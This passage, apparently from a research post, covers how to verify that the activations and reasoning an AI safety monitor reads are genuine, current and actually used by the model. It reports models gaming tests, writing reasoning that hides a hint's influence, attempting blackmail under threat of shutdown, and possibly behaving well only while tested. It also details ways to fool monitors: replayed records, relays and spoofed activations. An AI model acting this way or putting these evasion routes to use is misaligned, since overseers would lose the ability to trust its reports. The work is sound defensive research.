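Activation-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, compresses the whole hidden state. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has far fewer rows than the hidden state has activations. With a for the provider's activations and â for the verifier's, they compute

f = P a

f̂ = P â

d = ‖f − f̂‖

The provider sends only its fingerprint f, and d is the distance between f and the verifier's fingerprint f̂. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a small d suggests that the full lists are also close. For example, let P have the single row (0.6, 0, 0.8), and let a = (2, −1, 0.5). Then f = 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. If rounding gives the verifier â = (2.01, −1, 0.49), then f̂ is 1.598 and d is 0.002. If the provider instead used activations from another text, say (−1, 2, 0.5), f would be −0.2 and d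 would be about 1.8.

To set the threshold, the verifier collects distances from known honest runs on all the hardware it accepts. Karvonen and colleagues used 2,000 prompts per configuration and three models. They then tested whether the distances could be used to detect a provider that had quantized the model, or stored some of its numbers with fewer bits, to save money. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 4-bit weights, two tokens were enough for an AUC above 0.999.

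Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache was a harder test. Models store intermediate results, called keys and values, for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. A provider can save memory by storing these less precisely. The table gives the average number of bytes per token that each method needed to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of at least 0.999. The average can be below one byte because only some tokens carry a fingerprint.

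| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of GPU | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of GPU | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of GPU | 7.25 | 32 |

A replay of activations from an unrelated text should be much easier to detect than a slightly imprecise cache. Neither paper tested such a replay, but TOPLOC's results with hidden instructions are encouraging because the instructions changed only part of the input.

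### Checking the choice of tokens

The other method, Token-DiFR, needs no fingerprint at all. A model's last layer gives every possible next token a number, its logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Many serving programs then choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which controls how random the text is. The noise g_i comes from a pseudorandom generator and follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes each token's chance of being selected equal to its probability under the model. Anyone with the generator's seed can reproduce the noise.

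Suppose T = 1 and the logits of "yes", "no" and "maybe" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0. If one seed gives the noise values 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.3, so the model writes "no". Another seed might give 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, and the model would write "yes".

The verifier runs the model on the finished text, reproduces the noise and finds the token it would have chosen at each position. The score is the gap between that token's total and the total of the token the provider reported. With the first seed, "no" scores 0 and "yes" scores 0.3. Rounding usually changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so honest mismatches tend to be small. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs. These are the AUCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

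| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |

### Consistency is not generation

Matching activations show that a text and its activations are consistent, but not that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a malicious provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and send the resulting activations. The verifier would run the model over the same text and find a perfect match. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in TOPLOC, where a provider could let a cheap model write the reply and use the expensive one only for a single pass over it.

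In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with a wrong seed, the model itself generated the texts, but with sampling noise that the verifier hadn't asked for, so the activations were genuine. With false alarms limited to 1%, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting the wrong seed. Token-DiFR detected it almost perfectly within 100 tokens because it checks how the model sampled the text.

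An operator could write harmless reasoning, pass it through the monitored model, and present the monitor with both the text and its real activations. A probe would score the activations correctly, but the score would describe reasoning that the model never produced.

Recomputation detects activations that belong to another text, but it doesn't detect a complete old record replayed with its own text. If the model wrote a reply on Monday and the verifier recomputes it on Thursday, the activations will match the record. The tokens will also match if the record contains the seed used on Monday.

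### The seed as a nonce

The verifier can detect a replayed reply by sending an unpredictable seed with each request and requiring the model to sample with it. An old reply would then fail the check, because the new seed leads to different tokens. Unlike a signed nonce, the seed affects the computation, so a long reply that fits the seed shows that someone ran the model, or something very close to it, after the seed arrived.

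One short seed is enough to generate the sampling noise for a whole reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a sampler that produces the noise for each token by hashing the seed with the token's position. A verifier could also include the session and request numbers in the hash input so that no two sessions use the same noise.

The seed detects replays less reliably when replies are short or predictable. In the DiFR experiments, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched what the verifier expected under a wrong seed, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and the noise rarely changes the choice. If each token independently had an 85% chance of matching, an old 10-token reply would match completely about 20% of the time, and a 100-token reply about once in 11 million times. The experiments used chat prompts. A coding agent's tool calls are probably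 more predictable, so a replayed "run the tests" might match under almost any seed.

At temperature zero, the term T g_i disappears, so the seed has no effect. The verifier can instead put a random string in the prompt, which changes the activations of every token after it. Nobody seems to have measured how large that change is when the string is irrelevant to the task. Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a prompt to be harder to detect than the instructions they tested, so an old record might pass if the string barely changes the activations.

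The seed's secrecy also matters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) study attackers who smuggle out a model's weights by hiding data in its choice of tokens. In tests on four models, the 2026 paper's method detected every attacker who resampled tokens without knowing the seed, but only some of those who knew it. An attacker who knows the seed can see where two tokens nearly tie and swap tokens only there. A program that alters replies after the model has written them should therefore have no access to the seed.

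### Commit first, sample later

Nobody appears to have combined these techniques into a test of whether a monitor's activations are real and recent. A design that does so might work as follows:

1. The verifier sends a new seed with each request, or a random string if the temperature is zero.
2. The provider runs the model and the probe. It stores the text, the probe score and a fingerprint of the activations that the probe read.
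3. Before a deadline, the provider sends the verifier a hash covering all these records. This is a commitment, because the provider can't change a record afterwards without changing the hash.
4. The verifier then picks k records at random, and the provider hands over the text and other details for those.
5. The verifier runs the model on each text and checks the activations, the choice of tokens and the probe score.

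The provider has to commit to its records before it learns which ones will be checked, because otherwise it could compute only those honestly. Committing adds little work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate results from a run of Llama-2-7B. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses sampling, to select which layers cryptographic proofs will cover, and includes one run with a 70-billion-parameter model.

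If a fraction f of the records is false and the check detects every false record it examines, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of false records | 30 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 95.1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |

If a fraction f of the records are false, the verifier needs about 3/f random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The total number of records hardly matters. If 1% are false, about 300 checks are enough for either a hundred thousand records or ten million. Random sampling works well for faults that affect many records, such as a probe that has received the wrong activations since an update, but poorly against an attacker who needs to falsify only one. 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding a single false record among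 a million. An operator could check every record from high-risk sessions and sample the rest.

False alarms also accumulate. If 1% of honest records fail the check, a sample of 300 will contain about three failures, and the chance of at least one is 95%. To keep that chance near 1%, the verifier would need a threshold that only about one honest record in 30,000 exceeds. The DiFR experiments don't show how well such a strict threshold would work, since their results are for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their scores are also averages over batches from one faulty configuration. A single false record in a large batch would barely move the average, so the verifier has to score each record separately.

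When the verifier picks the sample live, after receiving the commitment, a dishonest provider also gets only one attempt to pass the check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the same formula for proofs that anyone can check later without contacting the provider. In these proofs, a hash of the commitment selects the parts to check, so a dishonest provider can keep changing its commitment until the hash selects only honest parts. To allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts, the default design checks 315 parts of every reply, even though it tolerates false results in up to half the computation.

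### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider that wants to keep its weights secret can't hand them to an outside verifier. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem in principle, because it shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Such proofs were long too slow for language models. A system called zkLLM would take about 13 minutes to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens from its 13-billion-parameter model. According to *Sable* (2026), zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds per parameter and token, which comes to 0.39 seconds per token for this model, so the published proving time of 803 seconds must have covered about 2,000 tokens together. Ong and colleagues estimated more than two weeks for a reply of that length because they applied the published times to each token separately.

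Newer systems are faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published figures and finds that proving takes roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token and checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the prefill time. A verifier that has the weights needs only about one prefill for each record it samples.

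A proof, like a signature, does not expire, so it also needs a nonce. Song lists replay among the ways a provider might cheat, where the provider returns a cached answer to an identical or similar request. The design makes the client's nonce part of the statement to be proved. Adding a linear probe to such a proof should add little computation, since the probe takes one multiplication per activation, but none of these systems was built to prove a monitor's score.

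FlashProve proves the computation of an integer version of the model. Song points out that the version serving customers uses floating-point numbers and can diverge from the integer version on long texts or when two tokens nearly tie. An honest provider might then be unable to prove what its model wrote. FlashProve-Next instead checks samples of the floating-point computation within a tolerance. In its full test so far, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

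### Differences in hardware

The tolerance for rounding differences lets a cheating provider make some small changes undetected, and accepting more kinds of hardware and software lets larger changes through. When Karvonen and colleagues combined honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B from several GPU setups, Token-DiFR could not detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and verifier used the same setup. One serving program produced such large differences that the researchers left it out of the honest group.

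Differences in software can also look like cheating. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services with higher scores used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the gap. The verifier needs the exact tokens that entered the model, including any the service added.

These problems matter less for detecting replay than for detecting quantization. A replay check only has to determine whether the activations came from this text or another one, and that difference should be far larger than the rounding differences between two GPUs. An operator that checks its own monitor can also record which machine handled each request and repeat the calculation on the same type of machine.

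### Reused text

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. With prefix caching, serving programs store the keys and values for that text and reuse them instead of recomputing them. The model computes no new hidden states for the reused part, so there are no new activations there for a probe to read or the provider to fingerprint.

Suppose an agent's instructions are 10,000 tokens long and the user adds a 200-token message. The provider could attach the fingerprints it saved when it first processed the instructions. A verifier who recomputed them would get a match, although they might be weeks old. This isn't an attack, and the activations are still right for that text and model. But they don't show that anything ran today, so the record should mark the instruction tokens as reused and identify the run that produced their fingerprints.

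A random string in the input changes the activations of the tokens after it, because in the usual type of language model each token's activations depend on earlier tokens, not later ones. A new seed doesn't do this, since it influences only the tokens the model generates. Putting the string at the start forces the model to process all 10,200 tokens again, which is slow and expensive. If the string comes after the instructions, the model can reuse the instructions' activations and has to compute only those for the string, the user's message and its own reply. That is probably enough for most purposes, since the new risk usually lies in the message and the reply.

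Recomputation can also reveal a faulty cache. If an operator updates the weights but forgets to clear the stored keys and values, the new model will use those computed by the old one. A verifier that computes everything from scratch with the new weights should detect the mismatch in the tokens that follow.

### Private weights

TOPLOC and both DiFR methods require the weights, which are available to a company that checks its own monitors and to anyone who checks an open-weight model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, notes that customers of a closed model, who lack reference weights, can only compare a service's answers with its earlier answers. This comparison may reveal that the model has changed, but not whether the current activations or probe scores are real.

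An outside auditor could work on a server inside the company's data centre, with access to the weights but no means of copying them. The auditor would then have to check that the company uses the same weights to serve its customers. The company could commit to those weights by publishing a hash of them. If the copy on the server has the same hash, Token-DiFR can then test whether replies to customers are consistent with that copy.

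### Relays to a clean copy

A relay defeats a check that uses special test prompts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a provider that recognizes known audit prompts and sends them to the genuine model, while sending customers' prompts to a cheaper one. The genuine model would use the new seed, return correct activations and meet the deadline. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could similarly pass checks at temperature zero by serving the right model only at that setting.

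The verifier can counter this by sampling ordinary traffic after the provider has committed to it. The customer, or the program that carries out an agent's tool calls, keeps a hash of every reply it receives. The verifier checks the text in each sampled record against this hash, then recomputes the record. Because any request might be sampled, the provider would have to send nearly all of them to the genuine model.

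In a subtler relay, an agent runs on one machine while a second machine with identical weights computes the activations for the record. Neither recomputation nor a proof can tell the two machines apart. Song states that the proof in FlashProve-Next shows possession of a correct computation, not which GPU performed it. This may do no harm to a probe, because the second machine produces the right activations for a given text and the probe will score them correctly. The danger is that the second machine receives a different text from the one the agent acted on, so comparing hashes matters more than identifying the machine.

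If it matters which machine produced a reply, rounding differences could help identify it. Wimbauer and colleagues first collected replies from 30 known setups. They then identified the serving software, attention software and type of GPU from the text of replies alone, without error at temperature zero and in some cases with as few as 113 prompts. The method could reveal a relay to a different type of machine, but not to one of the same type with the same software.

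### A score from the wrong layer or version

Even perfect fingerprints provide no evidence about the probe unless they cover the activations it read. TOPLOC computes its fingerprint from the last layer, but developers may train a probe on any layer. A provider could send correct last-layer fingerprints while a programming error of the kind Khatri warns about caused the probe to read activations from the wrong place.

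The probe from the first worked example has weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), a bias of −0.5 and an alert threshold of 0.5. It gave the hidden state (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.65, which is above the threshold. If the same token's activations one layer earlier are (−1, 2, 0.5) and the probe receives those instead, the weighted sum plus the bias is −0.9 and the score is about 0.29. The probe then raises no alert, even though both lists of activations are genuine, current and from the right text.

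The record therefore has to specify the layer and the exact point within it, and include hashes of the probe's and the model's weights. The verifier should compute the score itself as well as compare activations, using separately written code, since a copy of the provider's program would repeat the provider's mistake. If the documentation gives the wrong layer, even separate code will reproduce the faulty score. A few stored examples with known labels can catch this, because a probe on the wrong layer will probably misclassify many of them.

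Training can also change a model so that a probe reads its activations as harmless, and such activations are fresh and recompute correctly.

### Injecting a known vector

Recomputing activations requires a second run of the model. Changing the activations in a known way and checking whether the expected result arrives takes less computation. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an existing technique of this type, in which a protected part of a processor leaves the heavy calculations to an untrusted GPU and hides test inputs among the real activations. Because these calculations are linear, the protected part can combine stored results for two inputs, m₁ and m₂, to get the correct result for any mixture of them, such as 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₂. It can therefore make new tests without running the full calculation. The systems described store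 ten inputs with their results, so all their test inputs are mixtures of the same ten vectors, and an attacker who worked out those vectors could recognize the tests.

That technique checks the GPU's arithmetic. To check the path to a probe, the operator could add a known vector v to the hidden state at the layer the probe reads, multiplied by a secret random sign r of +1 or −1:

h′ = h + r v

s′ = s + r (w·v)

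If w·v is 0.3, the score rises by 0.3 when r is +1 and falls by 0.3 when r is −1. Recorded scores would not change with the new signs. The operator doesn't know s in advance, but it can multiply each score by the r used for that token and average the results. The average approaches 0.3 on a live path and 0 for a replay. If scores normally average 0, have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent from token to token, the average over 100 tokens has a standard error of 0.1, so the two cases are three standard errors apart. Scores of neighbouring tokens are usually related, so the test would need more tokens.

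This is a physical watermark applied to activations, and it has the same weakness. Anyone who knows the signs and the vector can add them to a recording. The random signs would have to come from a program the intruder doesn't control, acting before the point where the intruder could swap the activations.

The vector may also change what the model writes if it is strong enough. Researchers use the same operation to steer a model's behaviour. The operator can avoid this by altering only the copy that goes to the probe, but the test then covers only the path after the copying step. An intruder who replaced the activations with a recording before that step would go undetected, because the program would add the correct signs to the recording.

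If the operator alters the live activations, the model might notice. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers injected vectors representing known concepts into Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A weak random vector injected during ordinary work might be harder to notice, because it would not represent a known concept and nobody would be asking the model about it, but newer models may be better at detecting injections. A model that recognized the injection could not remove it from the activations already on their way to the probe, but it could behave well until the test was over.

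An operator could start by injecting vectors only in test sessions, where a changed answer does no damage, and measure how often a deliberately replayed recording passes the check. The operator could also run full recomputation in those sessions to count the failures missed by the injection test, which takes less compute.

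## Whether the reasoning a monitor reads is the reasoning the model used

A monitor that reads a chain of thought relies on three claims: the monitored model wrote the text (authorship), it wrote the text in this turn of the conversation (timing), and its answer depended on the text (dependence). Each claim can be true when the next is false. Suppose a coding agent reasons on Monday about a failing login test, and on Thursday a faulty runtime files that text under a session in which the same agent deletes a database. The model wrote the text, but in an earlier turn. Dependence can fail even when the model wrote the text in this turn. Suppose a student asks a multiple-choice question and mentions that a friend chose B. The model picks B because the friend did, then writes a plausible derivation of B that doesn't mention the friend. Its answer depended on the friend's choice, not on the derivation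 the monitor reads.

A model's actions can also depend on reasoning the model did not write. For example, a model may well act on reasoning that an operator wrote and inserted into its context.

Anyone with the model's weights can test whether the model wrote a text, and when, by recomputing the tokens with a seed that the verifier chose. Customers of a closed model can't do this, so they depend on whatever proof the provider attaches to the text.

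### The signature on Claude's reasoning

Developers' programs send requests to Claude through an API, which returns Claude's reasoning in thinking blocks, separate from the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its current developer documentation, describes a signature field in each block that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. To continue the conversation, the program sends the blocks back unchanged. The server then decrypts the copy, verifies that Claude generated it and puts the original reasoning back into the model's prompt.

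Despite its name, the signature field seems to hold encrypted text rather than a digital signature that anyone could check with a public key. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined the format in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and found what looks like authenticated encryption, which lets the holder of a secret key read the text and detect changes to it. So only Anthropic can verify a block, which it does when a program sends the block back. A monitor that reads a saved transcript can't check the field on its own.

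A block that passes this check is good evidence of authorship, as long as Anthropic's key is safe, but passing used to be little help in telling when the block was written. Green reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unmodified blocks in other sessions and even other accounts. Anthropic has since tied blocks from its newest models to their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the server runs a prefix check, which a block fails if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions or any earlier message has changed. Developers can choose whether a failure causes an error or makes the server answer without the block.

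A help-centre article with the same title, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, explains that the purpose is to prevent distillation, the unauthorized use of Claude's reasoning to train other models. The protection also depends on the model and the account:

| Model | Prefix check for accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Prefix check for older accounts | Block works only in its own or a linked account |
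|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

The prefix check is a form of context binding. It would catch Monday's reasoning about the login test if it were replayed in Thursday's database session, because the earlier messages differ. It would probably not catch a replay between two conversations that begin identically. If an agent starts every night with the same instructions and tools and the message "run the tests and fix any failures", Monday's first thinking block has the same prefix as Thursday's, and Anthropic doesn't appear to give blocks an expiry date. A developer could close this gap by putting a nonce in the first message, so that no two conversations begin alike.

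The check also ties each block only to the messages before it. Nothing in the documented check ties the last block in a transcript to the answer that follows, so someone who edits saved transcripts could leave the reasoning alone and replace the final answer.

Amazon, which also sells access to Claude, describes the field in two ways. AWS's *ReasoningTextBlock*, a reference page for programmers, calls the signature a hash of all the messages in the conversation and warns that changing earlier messages causes an error. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes it as Anthropic does, as the encrypted reasoning, which the API uses to verify that Claude generated the block. A plain hash of the messages wouldn't prove authorship, because anyone can compute one, while encrypted reasoning alone wouldn't be tied to a conversation. The error described on the reference page is consistent with the behavior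 of models and accounts that have a prefix check, but not the others. An operator who relies on the signature being tied to the conversation can test this by changing an early message in a trial conversation and seeing whether the request fails.

A check can fail without tampering. In January 2026 a fault at Anthropic caused invalid-signature errors for genuine blocks that developers had received on one cloud platform and sent to another. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) gives an eight-hour window for the affected responses. If an outside auditor resends a company's Fable 5.2 blocks from an unlinked account, the server drops them and answers anyway. The auditor would notice only by checking the list of dropped blocks in the response, and would still not know whether the blocks were genuine.

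### Summaries in place of reasoning

Customers can't read the encrypted reasoning. In October 2025 Anthropic still returned the full text from one older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but no current setting returns it. On recent models the readable part of a thinking block is empty by default, and developers who ask for text get a summary written by a different model.

An outside monitor therefore reads text derived from the signal. Suppose a coding agent writes 3,000 words of reasoning, including one sentence about returning the expected value directly because the real fix would take too long. The summary might say that the agent is "adjusting the function so that the test passes". That summary would be recent, accurate and from the right session, but it would leave out the sentence that reveals the shortcut.

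The encryption doesn't seem to protect the summary either. When a program sends a block back, the server reconstructs the reasoning from the encrypted copy. If the readable part was empty, the server ignores any text added there. Green found that the opaque fields in a block protect one another but the rest can change. A valid block is therefore no evidence that the summary next to it is the one Anthropic sent. To make later changes detectable, the program that receives the response would have to hash or sign the summary on arrival.

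Several recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. If a developer has requested reasoning summaries, these updates arrive in the same format as the summaries, and Anthropic states that the two can't be distinguished. A monitor could then treat a message written for that person as part of the model's reasoning.

Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all return encrypted reasoning to their customers. Many open-weight models show their full reasoning. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash partly because that model exposes its full chain of thought. A monitor of such a model gets the original text, but the text includes no proof that the model wrote it.

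### Asking for a random word

A customer could check for signs that the reasoning is fresh by asking the model to include a random word in it, such as "heliotrope". If the word appears, the model wrote at least that sentence after the request arrived, unless someone guessed the word or edited the text. Plain text is easy to edit, so a program that replays old reasoning could paste the word into it. An encrypted block resists editing, but the customer can't read it, and the model that summarizes it may leave the word out.

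Honest models may also fail the test, because many are bad at following instructions about their own reasoning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, gave models eight such instructions, including to start every sentence with a marker, to write in capitals and to avoid a certain word. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.078 and OLMo-3.1-32B 0.029, while GLM-5.2 reached about 0.5. Part of the reason for the low scores is that Qwen and OLMo start almost every chain of thought with "Okay", which breaks any rule that applies from the beginning. More than 63% of the low-scoring responses went wrong at the first token. Including a single random word, which none of the eight instructions required, may be easier, particularly if the model can put it anywhere.

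Forkast reports that OpenAI's score for models' control over their reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose these scores were the chances that a model includes a random word in its reasoning when asked, and that sessions were independent. An honest Astra session would lack the word 39% of the time, so one missing word would mean little. Ten misses in a row would happen by chance about one time in 12,000 and would be strong evidence of a loop or a broken feed. With Sol, an honest system would produce ten misses in a row about 17% of the time.

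Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that those better at adding text or changing its style were often easier to monitor. In a test where a monitor had to identify the physics theorems a model had used, these abilities had correlations with monitorability between 0.29 and 0.74. The correlation for leaving out a specified word was −0.55. The available evidence therefore doesn't support a simple version of the worry that a model that can add words on request might also be better at writing reasoning for show. However, with only 12 models these figures are rough, and none of the tests measured deliberate concealment.

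Even if the word appears every time, that is not evidence that the model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. The model can write "heliotrope" in its first line, fill a page with arithmetic, and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

### Changing the input

To test whether a model's output depends on its stated reasoning, researchers must change the input or the reasoning and see whether the rest of the output changes with it. This resembles a challenge-response check, in which a verifier sends an unpredictable input and tests whether the reply fits.

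Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed a widely used set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), the paper behind the company's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. It contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

| Type | Example | What the monitor looks for in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Science questions with and without a hint at the answer | The influence of the hint |
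| Process | Physics questions with known solution paths | The theorems the model applied |
| Outcome property | Questions about a chart whose image is missing | Signs that the model will answer as if it had seen the chart |

The intervention tests bear most directly on dependence. Other examples include an instruction to give wrong answers on purpose and a note about the user that could sway the model's advice. The procedure has three steps:

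1. Researchers run the model many times on two versions of each question, one with the intervention and one without.
2. They discard questions where the intervention had little effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same metric, discards cases in which it changed behaviour less than 5% of the time.
3. They run the remaining questions again, and a monitor reads the new chains of thought and judges whether the intervention influenced the result.

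The new runs in the last step prevent researchers from counting chance differences as effects of the hint, as they often would if they scored the same responses they had used for selection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* used 30 responses for each version. If a model chose B 20% of the time with or without a hint, the version with the hint would still produce at least three more Bs than the other version about one time in five.

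Even with clean data, nobody can tell from a single run whether the hint caused the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an outcome as caused by the intervention if it occurs with the intervention but would not have occurred without it. The same run can't happen both ways, so researchers estimate a minimum share from many runs. Let X = 1 if the hint is present, Y = 1 if the model gives the hinted answer, and Z = 1 if the monitor reports that the hint influenced it. Then

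R = [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] / P(Y=1 | X=1)

score = min(P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R, 1)

Suppose the model chooses B in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. Then R is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, so the hint caused at least 75% of the B answers in the hinted runs. If the monitor reports the hint's influence for 60% of those answers, the score is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* uses this score, which doesn't penalize a monitor for failing to report the hint's influence on the 25% of answers that the model might have given anyway.

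A monitor that reported an influence every time would get a perfect score, however. The OpenAI team's metric, g-mean², avoids this by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, the product of the two. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

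Melody Guan and colleagues found most of the leading models they tested fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce monitorability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation overall. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning behind its answers also improved monitorability.

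More recent results are mixed. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests and on one test of gaming a task. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models. Comparisons between models also depend on the test. When Van Deventer and colleagues ran six of the evaluations on 12 models, almost all scored near the maximum on two and near the minimum on a third, so those three tests could hardly separate better models from worse ones.

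### Changing the reasoning

Changing the reasoning gives more direct evidence than changing the input, because everything else stays the same. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic set out the basic methods in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake into it, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then let the model answer. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on it less.

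Later work measures the effect more precisely. *LIFT* (2025) changes one step of the reasoning and computes how far the probability of the original answer drops:

dependence on step i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a the answer, r the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the version with step i changed. If changing the step lowers the probability of a from 0.9 to 0.3, the result is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the result is 0, and the answer didn't depend on that step.

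This formula keeps the later steps unchanged, which can hide the effect of changing an earlier one. If step 2 is "the train leaves at 9:00" and step 5 repeats the time, the model can still recover the original time from there. *Project Ariadne* (2026) therefore replaces a step with one that contradicts it and has the agent regenerate all the later steps.

Removing text may also disturb a model simply because its answers usually follow reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to step in or hold back, includes neutral filler as a control. If the decision stays the same when filler replaces the reasoning, the model may depend only on having some text there. If the decision changes as much with filler as with truncated reasoning, the content probably matters.

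*Why2Speak* also uses the test in training. A correct decision earns a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut off. This reward could teach a model to delay its decision until the last line without making its stated reasons any truer. The paper therefore also compares the reason given in the text with the reason probes find in the model's activations.

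A model can respond to altered reasoning and still contradict itself. *RFEval* (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into models' work and checked whether their position stayed consistent from the insertion through to the answer. Most failures were contradictions between one part of the output and the next, and relatively few came from models ignoring the insertion. Accuracy did not indicate whether the reasoning was faithful, since models could reach the right answer with unfaithful reasoning and the wrong one with faithful reasoning.

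### Tasks that need no written reasoning

Critics of intervention tests point out that models can do many tasks without written reasoning. If a model can name the capital of France without it, deleting the reasoning won't change the answer. The test then detects no dependence on the reasoning, even if the text accurately described how the model reached the answer.

The usual reply is that monitoring matters most for work that is too hard to do without written steps, such as planning a long network intrusion. In a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning in unrelated text and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Researchers can identify the tasks that require written reasoning by running the model without it and keeping only the tasks it then fails.

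This reply is reasonable, but some harmful actions are easy enough for a model to carry out without written planning. Deleting a log, for example, takes one short command. The range of easy tasks also grows as models improve. According to Forkast, Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which a model can pass its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. The more work a model does this way, the less it has to write down. A list of tasks that required written reasoning for one model therefore has to be tested again for the next.

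### Text the model would not have written

Another objection is that a sentence the researcher inserts may not fit the rest of the reasoning, so the model ignores or corrects it. The answer then stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the original sentence had no effect.

*Thought Branches* (2025) tested scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten edits to the model's reasoning hardly changed how often it did either, and neither did inserting sentences from other models or from the same model in other contexts. The effects were much larger when the model rewrote the passage itself, by sampling new text from that point. For some passages, this eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing altogether.

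Resampling therefore answers much of the objection, though it takes many more runs and can't test an alternative that the model would almost never write. It doesn't always increase the measured effect, since sentences about self-preservation had little influence under either method. In these scenarios, the model would mostly have acted the same way if it hadn't written "I have to avoid being shut down" just before a blackmail attempt, even though a monitor would naturally take that sentence for the motive.

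In the study, the model largely disregarded its own sentences when they came from other contexts. A monitor reading the transcript might not disregard this misplaced reasoning, because it would be in the model's usual style.

### Tests on closed models and single transcripts

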